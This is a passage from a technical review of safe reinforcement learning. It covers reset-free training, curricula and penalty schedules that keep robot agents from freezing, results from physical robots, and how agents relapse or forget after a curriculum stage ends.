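A mistaken block is hard to correct because the agent never takes the action and so never learns that it could have returned. In the walkway example, if the agent's estimate of its chance of returning from the middle is too low, at 0.35, it stays at the start and gets no practice at returning from anywhere else. A fixed penalty can trap an agent in a similar way, but lowering the penalty would not help here because the abort rule stops the agent.

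Discounting also limits how far the agent can go. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain reward of 1 that is 92 steps away is worth just under 0.4. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent could never visit a goal that far from home, even if it always got back.

The three rules performed about equally well on the robot tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that value functions may generalise better in these tasks, so that experience in one state also corrects the estimates for nearby states. The gridworld agent had to learn about each square separately.

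Like safety cost, the number of manual resets is informative only alongside the success rate, since an agent that never leaves home needs none.

### Goals that cannot be undone

Some tasks, such as gluing two parts together, cannot be undone. Leave No Trace assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states with maximum reward. In a second gridworld, Eysenbach and colleagues included two equally rewarding goals, one of which the agent could not leave. The forward policy did not favor either goal, but early aborts steered it away from the irreversible one.

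If the only goal were the permanent one, the same safeguard would make the task impossible. The agent cannot return from that goal, so once the reset policy has learned this, any positive threshold for the chance of return blocks the final step. The agent could wait next to the goal indefinitely. A designer could exempt the goal from the rule, but every success would then require a manual reset.

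*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the requirement to return. A second policy takes over when the estimated risk of a violation is too high. It only has to guide the agent to a nearby safe state, so the agent can still pursue an irreversible goal as long as reaching it is safe. The paper tests this method on six simulated tasks.

The recovery policy first learns from recorded examples of violations, which a person can collect under supervision. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. The method had the most successes and the fewest violations of all those tested on this task.

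To make progress, the task policy must learn what happened after it proposed an action, even when the recovery policy replaced that action. Otherwise it keeps proposing the same unsafe action without learning that this only triggers a recovery. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out this correction, the agent rarely succeeded.

Their main measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

By this measure, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation. However, an agent that does nothing scores 1, while one with 50 successes and 99 violations scores 0.51.

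### Growing outwards from the goal

The peg experiment resembles an earlier method that starts at the goal and works backwards. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) requires only one example of a state in which the task is complete. The algorithm takes short random walks from that state and uses the states it passes through as new starting points. After each round of training, it keeps the starting points from which the agent succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and takes further random walks from them. It also mixes in some older starting points so that the agent doesn't forget them.

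The experiments used a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only when it succeeded. In one task it had to fit a ring over a peg, and in the other it had to insert and turn a key. The test starting points covered a region within 40 centimetres of the goal.

Agents trained from starting points spread evenly over this region succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and 2 per cent with the key. Even these figures overstate what the agents had learned. The ring was already on the peg in 14 per cent of the test states for the ring task, and Florensa and colleagues report that the agents succeeded reliably only from positions this close to the goal. Agents trained with the reverse curriculum also learned to succeed from many distant starting points.

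This helps interpret the peg experiment in Leave No Trace. The agents in the comparison also sometimes started close to success, but that was not enough. Concentrating practice where the agent sometimes succeeds also mattered. In a further test, growing the set of starting points from all previous ones, including those that were too easy or too hard, slowed learning.

These experiments had no safety penalty, but the break-even calculation suggests how a reverse curriculum might prevent freezing. In the first section's example, where the goal was worth 6, any multiplier above 0.3 discouraged a beginner from trying. If the beginner started near the goal, succeeded half the time and averaged 0.1 violations per attempt, the break-even multiplier would be 6 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 30. This advantage would last only if the agent improved fast enough as its starting points moved farther from the goal.

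The method requires the designer to be able to place the agent in any state, which usually means using a simulator. Random actions must also be able to lead from the goal to all the relevant starting points and back. If the task includes an irreversible step, such as dropping down from a ledge, a random walk from the bottom never reaches the top. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) adds that random walks are likely to miss difficult states, and instead works backwards along a recorded demonstration.

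### One demonstration and many simulators

*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) combines demonstrations with large-scale simulation. The agent first starts near the end of a successful demonstration. Whenever it succeeds consistently from one point, its starting point moves a few steps earlier. Once it can complete the task from the beginning of the demonstration, it practises from other initial positions, prioritising those where it succeeds only some of the time.

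Choi and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated robot tasks that gave a reward only for success. The method ran 1,024 copies of the simulation in parallel. With one demonstration per task, it was the only method tested that reached an average success rate near 100 per cent within an hour. The agent did almost as well when given only the demonstration's states, without the actions.

The simulator restores recorded states directly, so the agent doesn't need to know how to undo anything. The method could therefore also work for irreversible goals. These tasks have no safety penalty, so it is unclear how the method would combine with one. The learning algorithm could also be a difficulty, because PPO failed completely in this setup, and many of the safe-learning methods in earlier sections build on it.

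When Choi and colleagues ran only 16 copies of the simulation and chose initial positions evenly, the agent also failed completely at stacking one cube on another. Choosing more positions close to the demonstration helped. A single demonstration leads the agent to the reward once, but the agent may still find almost no reward from positions that differ too much from those in the demonstration.

### Going only part of the way back

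Outside a simulator, the agent has to travel to its next starting point itself. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, point out that it need not go all the way back. Their method, VaPRL, chooses

the state closest to the start from which V(state, goal) ≥ ε

V is the agent's estimated ability to reach the goal from a state, and ε is a threshold. Suppose the start is 10 metres from the goal and the agent's chance of success is 0.9 from 2 metres away, 0.5 from 4 metres and 0.1 from 6 metres. If these are the available states and ε is 0.4, the agent goes back to 4 metres and tries again from there. As it improves, it starts from further away, until it starts from the full 10 metres.

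In Leave No Trace, a threshold limits how far the agent may go from the start. VaPRL's threshold instead limits how far from the goal the agent begins, so the agent succeeds often at every stage. VaPRL trains a single policy both to reach the goal and to travel to the next starting point.

Sharma and colleagues report that VaPRL needed about a thousand times fewer resets than ordinary training. On their most difficult task, with a simulated robot hand, it performed 2.5 times as well as the next best method. They restrict the method to environments where the agent cannot get permanently stuck, and suggest adding walls to keep objects within reach. Such walls remove a danger that might otherwise make an agent too cautious.

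### Asking for help when stuck

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues removed such walls in *When to Ask for Help* (2022). They adapted two sparse-reward tasks from EARL, a benchmark for learning with few resets. In one, the agent must place a mug at a target but can drop it out of reach. In the other, the agent must insert a peg but can knock it off the table.

The PAINT method trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and requests a manual reset when it predicts that the agent is in one. To train the classifier, a person labels past states as reversible or not. Once the agent is stuck it stays stuck, so the person only has to find when it got stuck. They can check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the relevant half, and so on, which takes about 17 checks for 100,000 steps.

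Averaged over five seeds, PAINT needed 80 manual resets for the mug task and 124 for the peg task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. By the end of training, it succeeded almost every time on the mug task. Leave No Trace and an adapted method by Grinsztajn and colleagues needed many more resets. The latter uses no labels and learns to predict which of two states came first. An order that is easy to predict suggests that the change between the states is hard to reverse.

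The comparison with Leave No Trace is not entirely fair. Xie and colleagues had Leave No Trace call for help after one failed attempt to return, although Eysenbach and colleagues had found that allowing more attempts reduces the number of manual resets. An agent early in training often fails to return from states that it could escape with more skill, and PAINT avoids asking for help in those cases.

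PAINT also required more preparation. For the mug task, it received 50 demonstrations of the task, 50 of undoing it and 1,000 examples of irreversible states. A person gave about 1,000 more labels during training. Sparse rewards are much less of an obstacle when the agent has seen the task completed 50 times, so these experiments provide little evidence about an agent that has to find its first success alone.

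Two methods used fewer resets than PAINT but performed worse. One variant, in which the agent asked for help whenever its expected task reward was low, needed about half as many resets but had a lower success rate. MEDAL, an earlier method without a rule for requesting help, received only ten resets and made no meaningful progress.

Overly cautious predictions can also restrict exploration without showing up in the results. Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in a maze with trenches that the agent could not leave. By the end of training, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including safe areas. The researchers consider this helpful because it keeps the agent on the right path. But the agent had ten demonstrations of that path from the beginning. Without them, the same error could have kept the agent from finding the only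 route to the goal.

The agent scored zero for getting stuck in the maze, the same as for never reaching the goal. Failed attempts therefore never scored worse than standing still, so the maze does not test whether the method keeps an agent from freezing under a heavy penalty.

### How much a recoverable crash should cost

When an agent can recover from a mistake, the learning algorithm should take this into account. In *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), a ready-made controller frees a small racing car after each crash, and driving continues. Standard algorithms still treat the crash as the end of the episode, so the agent learns as if it had lost all future reward. Honda and colleagues call this a hidden collision penalty.

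The size of the hidden penalty can be estimated from the simulation of a short indoor track. Recovery took 38 steps on average and the discount factor was 0.99, so future reward after a recovery should keep 0.99³⁸, or 68 per cent, of its value. The expected return far from a crash was about 26. If it is similar after a recovery, the hidden penalty is 68 per cent of 26, or about 18. The penalty that the designers chose was at most 3 at the speed limit.

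ReBound discounts future reward by the time recovery takes. It also subtracts the average reward at each step to stabilise learning. The table shows the results on this track over five seeds, with ten test episodes each. Test episodes ended at the first crash.

| Method | Return | Episodes ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| ReBound | 139.7 | 3% |
| Crash ends the episode | 52.9 | 70% |
| Crash ends the episode, average reward subtracted | 18.2 | 23% |
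| Recovery treated as instantaneous | 11.1 | 100% |
| Planning controller without learning | 7.6 | 0% |

The agent in the third row settled at a speed of 0.59 metres per second on a track with a limit of 3, which is consistent with a hidden penalty causing excessive caution. But the agent in the second row had the same hidden penalty and crashed often. Honda and colleagues found that its value function did not capture the sudden drop in value just before a crash, so it did not learn when to slow down. The planning controller had a perfect safety record because it stopped in front of walls.

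Removing the hidden penalty did not always help. With another learning algorithm, ReBound improved the return on two of three tracks and reduced it on the third. The car earns reward for speed at every step, so it always has an incentive to move, which an agent with a sparse reward would lack.

### Falling back on a policy that already works

The early stages of learning to return are risky because the reset policy is still a beginner. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a safe but mediocre policy from the start, which the designer can obtain from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent take an action only if

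cost so far + predicted cost under the fallback policy < d

where d is the safety budget. The prediction is deliberately pessimistic where the agent knows little about the environment. With a budget of 0.1 and a cost so far of 0.03, the agent may take an action with a predicted further cost of 0.05, but not one with 0.08. If it may not proceed, the fallback policy takes over.

The agent practises in a learned model of the environment. An episode ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from then on. The agent therefore benefits from staying in control only if it can do better. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to explore.

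Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SOOPER stays within the budget throughout learning with high probability and converges to the best policy. The proof requires the best policy's cost to be strictly below the budget, which rules out a budget of zero.

In Leave No Trace, an overly cautious agent stays near its starting point because early aborts keep stopping it, whereas an overly cautious SOOPER agent still performs at least some of the task if its fallback policy can. If the only safe policy the designer can supply is to stand still, the SOOPER agent has to rely on its exploration bonus to start moving.

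## Tests on physical robots and other systems outside simulation

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulation. When researchers use a physical robot, they usually train the policy under a curriculum in simulation and then copy the finished policy onto the robot. This tests whether the policy works in the real world, but all the falls during training are simulated. Testing safety during learning requires training on the physical robot itself.

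### Raising the penalty in simulation

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kilograms. The training penalised joint torque and joint speed, among other things. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties were light, and heavy penalties made it stand still. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that standing is "already a good local minimum" when movement is heavily penalised, meaning that small changes to the policy only make the score worse.

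Their remedy is a gradual relative of the two-stage reward curricula described earlier. They multiply every cost term, except those that define the task, by a factor k. After each training iteration, k changes as follows:

k ← k^0.997

k starts at 0.3. Each iteration raises it to a power just below 1, which makes a number between 0 and 1 slightly larger, so k climbs towards 1 without passing it. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend choosing a starting value that keeps the robot from tending to stand still early in training, which a designer can check within the first hundred iterations.

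Training the walking policy took four hours on a desktop computer. The policy followed commands on the real ANYmal robot for five minutes without a failure. A second policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 per cent faster than the robot's previous record, and a third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested.

These policies clearly did not freeze. There is less evidence that the curriculum was the reason, because the comparisons on the robot varied the simulator's motor model and not the penalty schedule. Those comparisons do show why hardware tests matter, since policies trained with two other motor models could not take a single step without falling.

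### Penalty schedules in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects still raise penalties during simulated training. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), all penalties rise linearly from zero to their final values. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to make contact at chosen points, some penalties rise from zero with the difficulty level instead. The robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages of the task in an episode, and down if it completes fewer than five.

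Under *GeCCo*'s rule, a robot that freezes drops to an easier level with lighter penalties, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues' factor keeps rising whatever the robot does. *GeCCo* also ends the episode if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds.

A designer may have to schedule many penalties. The walking reward in *Shape Your Body* (2026), for example, includes 19. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that combines penalties, commanded speed and variation in the simulated physics into a single scale with ten levels. It criticizes such designs for relying heavily on knowing in advance what will be difficult for the robot.

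Changing the reward is an alternative to staging the penalty. In one 2026 paper, a robot must follow a speed command without ending the episode early. With only the basic reward for matching the commanded speed, it moved cautiously and never crossed the terrain. *Light-Loco-Parkour* therefore adds a bonus whenever the robot's forward speed is within a range around the commanded speed.

### Counting collisions after transfer

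Ovinnikov and colleagues use a curriculum that gives a simulated robot extra practice where a neural network predicts danger. They also tested the resulting policies on real ANYmal robots. For each method, the robots crossed a 25-centimetre-high step 300 times in one test, and climbed and descended a staircase 50 times in the other.

| Measure | Standard progression | Curriculum based on learning progress | Curriculum based on predicted risk |
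|---|---|---|---|
| Step: crossings with a shin collision, per 100 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Step: foot scuffs, per 100 | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |
| Stairs: trips with a shin collision, out of 50 | 33 | – | 0 |
| Stairs: completed trips, out of 50 | 49 | – | 50 |

In the staircase test, the robot had fewer collisions than with the standard policy and completed every trip at practically the same speed. It therefore didn't avoid collisions by standing still, a possibility that the simulated test did not rule out.

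The robot scuffed its feet on the step twice as often with this method as with the curriculum based on learning progress. The safety cost counted contact with the thighs and shins but not the feet, so training did less to discourage scuffs. The step results come from three training runs per method, while the staircase test compared only one policy of each kind.

### Learning on the machine

Few humanoid robots learn this way. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that every fall on a real robot requires a reset and wears down the hardware. In simulation, its method reduced falls during training by 81 per cent compared with a version that used weaker joint control and ignored the body's symmetry.

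Four studies did train on physical robots. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used a small four-legged robot called Minitaur. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) taught a robot hand to handle objects. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) trained a four-legged robot much heavier than Minitaur. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a robot arm to support a small humanoid.

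| Study | Robot and task | Training time | Human interventions | Result | Falls or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur, 7 kg, walking forwards and backwards | 1.5 hours on flat ground, 5.5 on a mattress, 4.5 on doormats | 0, 0 and 2 resets in three runs on flat ground; 20 to 30 on the other surfaces | Walked both ways on all surfaces | Falls counted only in simulation |
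| Gupta and colleagues | Four-fingered hand on an arm, turning an object or inserting a pipe | About 60 hours; about 25 hours | None during training | About 70% success; about 60% | Frequent drops, no damage reported |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | Unitree B1, 60 kg, walking | Almost 1 hour | Turned around near the edge of the test area, number not given | 0.3 metres per second | No falls in five trials |
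| Hu and colleagues | ToddlerBot, 3.4 kg, walking on a treadmill | 20 minutes, after training in simulation | Resets done by the arm | Twice its initial speed | Falls not counted |

None of these robots was trained with both a heavy safety penalty and a rare reward. The three walking robots earned reward for speed or distance at every step, and the hand had no safety penalty. The studies are therefore better evidence about safety and human effort than about freezing.

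### Limiting tilt while learning to walk

Minitaur learns one policy for walking forwards and another for walking backwards. At the start of each episode, a program picks the direction that leads towards the centre of the training area. Each policy therefore undoes the other's movement, much like the reset policy in Leave No Trace. An earlier system that learned only one direction needed hundreds of human interventions in a single run.

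Ha and colleagues also limited the tilt of the robot's body to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways, using an adaptive multiplier. A robot that stands level is well inside these limits, so its multiplier falls. Based on the earlier analysis of positive budgets, this would tend to get a frozen robot moving.

In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times during training with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. The best fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but a penalty a hundred times as heavy lowered the reward. Searching for the best weight on a real robot would cause more falls. Minitaur also relied on a hand-designed controller to stand up after a fall, which took more than 12 seconds each time.

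Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong adjust the penalty according to how close the robot is to its limit, instead of how long it has trained. With a single tilt penalty, the rule is

penalty weight = (tilt / limit)², capped at 1

reward weight = 1 − penalty weight

The tilt limit is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. At half the limit, forward speed has a weight of 0.75 and the penalty a weight of 0.25. At the limit, speed has no weight. The method uses a cautious estimate of tilt that accounts for random exploration. Early in training, a robot that stands level receives almost no penalty and can improve its score only by moving.

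In simulation, the robot reached 0.6 metres per second after 500 episodes, about twice its speed with a well-chosen fixed penalty. It almost never exceeded the tilt limit with either method. The real robot stayed within the limit in all 300 of its episodes, and its slack safety ropes gave it no support.

The rule was not enough on a field of uneven steps, where the robot's first attempts failed. The researchers therefore started its training from a gait in which it trotted on the spot, and it learned to hop over the steps. This resembles a small curriculum, since the robot could already lift its feet before it had to move forward.

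### Skills that reset one another

Gupta and colleagues divided object handling into four skills: moving an object to the centre of the table, picking it up, flipping it into the palm and turning it. The designer specifies which skill the robot should practise in each situation. If the robot drops the object, it goes back to the centring skill and works through the other skills again.

At first the robot spends most of its time on centring. As it improves, it gets more chances to practise the later skills, a progression the paper calls a "natural curriculum". In harder simulated tasks, a method based on Leave No Trace that used a single reset policy never reached the later skills.

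A script controlled the position of the robot's arm during pick-up, and the fingers stayed fixed while the arm inserted the pipe. Dropping an object was harmless, and the hand was sturdy enough to run for about 100 hours without breaking. The experiment shows that a sequence of skills can replace human resets for days at a time, but it does not test learning where mistakes are dangerous.

### Lowering a robot's support

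Of the four studies, only Hu and colleagues' uses a real robot to compare withdrawing protection on a schedule with keeping it constant. Elastic ropes connect the humanoid's shoulders to a separate arm, which follows the robot's horizontal movements and lifts it back up after a failure. Over 50,000 steps, the arm descends two centimetres, which reduces its support to almost nothing.

The humanoid had already learned to walk in simulation. During treadmill training, Hu and colleagues kept its policy network fixed and adjusted only a small set of numbers that describe the physics of its surroundings. They trained it with three random seeds under each of three support schedules, then tested it with the arm in the low position.

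| Support during training | Sideways tilt in the test (radians) | Vertical force on the arm (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | 0.151 | 2.40 |
| Always low | 0.199 | 3.24 |
| Gradually lowered | 0.093 | 0.95 |

With constant high support, the training reward rose quickly, but performance collapsed once the arm was lower because the robot had learned to rely on it. With constant low support, the robot fell often early on, which produced poor training data and slowed its progress. Gradually lowering the arm avoided both problems, which is good evidence that the timing of protection matters outside simulation.

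The failures were a loss of stability, though, and not a refusal to move. The reward depends only on how closely the robot matches the target speed v*:

reward = exp(−100 × (v − v*)²)

At a target of 0.15 metres per second, standing still earns about 0.11 per step, compared with 1 for walking at the right speed, so the reward always favoured walking. The support also reached its lowest point only at the end of training, which left little time for further learning without it.

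In a second experiment, the humanoid hung from the arm and learned to swing from scratch in 15 minutes. It did best when the arm amplified its swings for part of the training. It also did better when the arm dampened its swings than when the arm stayed still.

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) also uses a curriculum because learning to balance at arbitrary points was unstable without one.

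### Language models that plan and act

Training language models can also involve a trade-off between safety and finishing a task. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write plans for robots, such as a safe order for stacking blocks. The models first learned from verified plans, then practised by reinforcement learning on problems that shifted from easy to hard over three phases.

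The reward ranks a safe but incomplete plan above any plan that violates a safety rule, and a successful plan above both. If success were rare, a model could learn from this ranking to write safe plans that achieve nothing. The results count such plans separately, so this can be checked. The table averages the published percentages over four types of task, with 50 test problems each.

| Model and stage | Success | Safety violations | Safe but goal not reached |
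|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, after learning from examples | 87.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-8B, after learning from examples | 72.0% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-8B, after reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Neither model drifted towards inaction, but both already solved most problems before the penalty was introduced. The experiments also do not compare reinforcement learning with and without the curriculum. Fan and colleagues ran a safe plan on a small robot arm, which stacked the blocks without a collision, while a deliberately unsafe sequence caused a collision. The arm only carried out finished plans, so no learning took place on it.

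*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) adds a yes-or-no penalty for violations to the training of agents, without changing their instructions or the learning method. With restricted permissions, the penalised agent completed the task safely in 91.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 72.9 per cent before training and 25.0 per cent after training for the task alone. When its permissions were widened, the penalised agent made more external requests and did more useful work, so it had not simply become cautious. Even the untrained agent reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so this was not a rare-reward problem. Neither study tests staging directly by training the same agent under the same penalty with and without easier tasks first.

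## What happens after the protective stage ends

Experiments that continue training after the switch give the most direct evidence on whether a curriculum prevents freezing or postpones it. The best-studied case is the reward curriculum of Freitag and colleagues, where the agent learns the task before facing penalties. They posted their first paper in October 2024, revised it in February 2025 and published a follow-up in 2026. Their conclusions about what the agent needs to keep when the penalties begin differ across the three versions.

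### What the agent carries across the switch

In the 2025 revision, Freitag and colleagues erased either the agent's neural networks or its memory of past steps at the switch. They ran four seeds on each of three simulated control tasks: spinning an object with a finger, making a two-legged walker run, and swinging up a pole on a cart. Erasing the networks removed most of the curriculum's benefit, while erasing the memory changed little. Agents with new networks still had records of earlier successes, but these evidently could not make up for the lost skill.

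The first version of the paper suggests the opposite. In its experiment, simulated mobile robots trained for 1 million steps and switched to the full reward halfway through. Robots that kept their memory reached the goal in 66 per cent of episodes, compared with 42 per cent for robots trained directly. Robots that lost their memory did better than directly trained robots before the switch but worse by the end.

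The robots that kept their memory also received 50,000 extra network updates at the switch. The extra updates do not explain the difference, because keeping the memory helped even with the usual 1,000 updates.

| Version | Test | Transition | Networks erased | Memory erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Mobile robot, 10 seeds | Sudden | – | Success fell below direct training |
| February 2025 | Three control tasks, 4 seeds | Sudden | Most of the benefit lost | Little change |
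| 2026 | Finger spin and a robot-arm task, 2 seeds | Gradual, over 200,000 steps | Brief instability, similar final result | More variable, similar final result |

The 2026 paper calls reuse of experience critical for stability, which is compatible with its finding that final performance hardly changed. Freitag and colleagues explain that the slow transition hides the effect of erasing the memory, because the agent refills it while the penalty is still light. A quarter of the way through the transition to a final weight of 0.5, the behaviour terms count only a seventh as much as the task terms. This probably also explains why erasing the networks did less harm than in 2025, since a new network can relearn the task under a light penalty.

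The difficulty of the task matters too. In a 2025 workshop version, Freitag and colleagues conclude that the trained networks help agents find better solutions and that the memory becomes important in the harder mobile-robot task. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason. It notes that if an agent loses its memory and the last layer of its network, it can learn worse than a new agent, even on a task it has already practised. The agent then has to learn from nearly random actions.

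### When to switch

In the 2025 revision, Freitag and colleagues found that their automatic switch led to faster learning than fixed switches after an eighth, a third or half of training. In the first version, robots that switched after 500,000 steps did better than those that switched after 200,000 or 350,000. However, a later switch gives the agent more time to learn the task and leaves less time for its performance to decline under the penalty, so either effect could explain a better final score.

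The 2026 comparison is more informative because it includes long training after the switch. It covers five tasks, each with 2 million training steps and a penalty that rises to full strength over 100,000 steps. The last column shows the training time left once the penalty reaches full strength.

| Fixed switch | Final performance | Steps at full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 steps | Lower, but better than direct training | 1.65 million |
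| 500,000 steps | Similar to the automatic switches | 1.40 million |
| 1,000,000 steps | Similar to the automatic switches | 0.90 million |

Agents that switched to the full penalty at 500,000 steps did about as well as those that switched at 1 million, despite spending 500,000 more steps under it. If the penalty had steadily worn away their skill, they should have done worse. The agents that switched earliest still did better than agents trained for the same total time without a curriculum. These results are fairly good evidence that a curriculum can have lasting benefits under a moderate penalty. However, the penalty was for large or jerky movements rather than accidents, and averages over five tasks could hide a relapse on one of them.

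Freitag and colleagues compared an instant switch to the full reward with gradual transitions over 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and found that the gradual transitions did only slightly better. They suggest that agents cope with the instant switch because the full reward still includes the task reward they have already learned to earn.

### Agents that never reach the switch

Two of the three automatic rules in the 2026 comparison never triggered the switch in a task where a simulated fish swims to a target. One required the task reward to pass a threshold, and the other was the predicted-return rule from the earlier paper.

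These two rules produced the highest average task reward, partly because the fish never faced the penalty in runs that never switched. Researchers should therefore exclude those runs from averages or report them separately. Freitag and colleagues chose a third rule, which switches when the task reward stops improving, because its settings do not depend on the task.

An agent that never switches can also score badly on the full reward because it has no incentive to avoid large actions. This may be why the curriculum did worse than direct training on the same fish task in the 2025 revision. At the lighter penalty, the curriculum scored −314 and direct training scored −26.

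### Relapse into inaction or wild movement

Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that some policies that succeed in the first stage deteriorate in the second, but they do not say how many. Readers can partly reconstruct the number from the published scores. Each episode in these tasks lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, the policy earns a task reward of up to 1, minus a penalty equal to the strength of the action (up to 1) times the penalty weight.

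The clearest sign of a relapse into inaction comes from swinging up the pole with the SAC algorithm:

| Penalty weight | Direct training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 268 ± 690 | 725 ± 2 |
| 1.0 | −76 ± 4 | −79 ± 2 |

The first stage has no penalty, so it is the same for both penalty weights. All four staged agents ended up with good policies at the lighter weight, but at the heavier weight all four scored about the same as the direct agents. If those agents earned no task reward, a score of −79 means their actions averaged 8 per cent of full strength, too little to swing up the pole.

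Stopping was a mistake here, because the policy trained with the lighter weight would score at least 450 under the heavier one. This holds even if the table scores each policy with its own training weight. The curriculum therefore seems to have only delayed inaction, although the training curve would have to show that these four agents could swing up the pole before the switch. The near-zero success rates under the heaviest penalty in the 2026 robot-arm tests may be a similar case, but it is unclear whether a better policy existed there.

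In a task where the agent catches a ball in a cup, the curriculum with the TD3 algorithm scored 439 ± 760 at the heavier weight. Over four seeds, these figures fit three runs at about 880 and one at about −880. To score −880, an agent has to use at least 88 per cent of full strength on average, so the agent in that run was thrashing about rather than freezing. It may have become unstable after the switch, or never learned the task and so never reached the switch.

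In the first version of the paper, the mobile robot started delaying again after the protective stage ended. Robots without their old memory took longer over each episode and reached the goal less often. Robots that kept their memory also took longer at first, but they recovered and eventually reached the goal in fewer steps than directly trained robots. The directly trained robots often moved back and forth near the start, collecting rewards for good behaviour.

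These examples show that relapse happens and can take several forms. They are not enough to estimate reliably how often it happens, because the papers mostly report averages over two to four seeds.

### Old experience can delay forgetting

An agent may perform well after a switch only because it is still learning from old data. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four different angles, with 500,000 steps for each angle in turn. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost its skill at the first angle soon after the switch to the second. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million.

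SAC's memory held 1 million steps, so after step 1 million it began to overwrite data from the first task. SAC's skill declined as the old data disappeared. An experiment that ended at step 1 million would have suggested that SAC does not forget.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2026 study by Freitag and colleagues, whose agents also had a memory of 1 million steps. Their mobile robot trained for 1 million steps in total, so it kept all its first-stage data. On the tasks with 2 million steps, if the memory discards the oldest data first, an agent that switched at step 500,000 had no first-stage data left after step 1.5 million, while one that switched at step 1 million kept some until the end of training.

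The comparison with parking is imperfect. Freitag and colleagues recalculate the reward for old steps, so the agent can use the old data to learn about the current objective. An agent that keeps reaching the goal also replaces old successes with new ones. But if the agent has stopped trying to reach the goal, its memory may contain the only successes it can still learn from, and these will eventually disappear.

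A curriculum only has to produce an agent that can do the last task, so forgetting an easier task is a problem only when the agent also loses a skill that the last one requires. Many of the safe-learning methods in earlier sections build on PPO and don't keep a long record of past experience, which would slow this forgetting.

Nolle and colleagues tried to protect PPO's skills by penalising changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Performance on those tasks fell by an average of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 without this protection, and by 0.76 with the best settings. Mixing all four tasks at random worked much better, with agents performing about as well as those trained on each task separately. This requires knowing the tasks in advance, as a curriculum designer usually does.

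The order also mattered. Agents that began with parallel parking, which was hard for all three tested algorithms, later did worse at the easier angles. This supports starting with tasks that the agent can learn.

### Forgetting the constraint

A change of task can also make an agent unsafe, even when the safety rule stays the same. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, violations by the safe-learning method CPO rose sharply. They rose again when the button task returned.

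Some of the other methods were safer but seldom completed the tasks:

| Method | Success rate | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety method | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 55,758 |
| Adaptive multiplier with damping | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with protected network settings | 88% | 130,253 |
| The same, plus a fixed penalty | 14% | 25,014 |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty, which lowered success from 88 to 14 per cent even though the tasks gave regular feedback on progress. The table does not show whether the arms stopped moving, but PPO-Lagrangian's substantial cost suggests that its agents moved during at least part of training.

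Measures of forgetting can mislead in the same way as safety costs. The method with a 1 per cent success rate had the best forgetting score in the experiment because it had learned almost nothing to forget. An earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), also found a trade-off between safety and retention. CPO forgot more than a method designed to retain skills, but that method did not account for safety.

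### Losing the ability to learn

An agent that relapses may also have more trouble recovering, because neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes it to how reinforcement learning keeps changing the objective while starting each new round from the previous solution. Switching stages adds another such change, and *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for studying the problem, describes the loss as more severe when the environment changes more.

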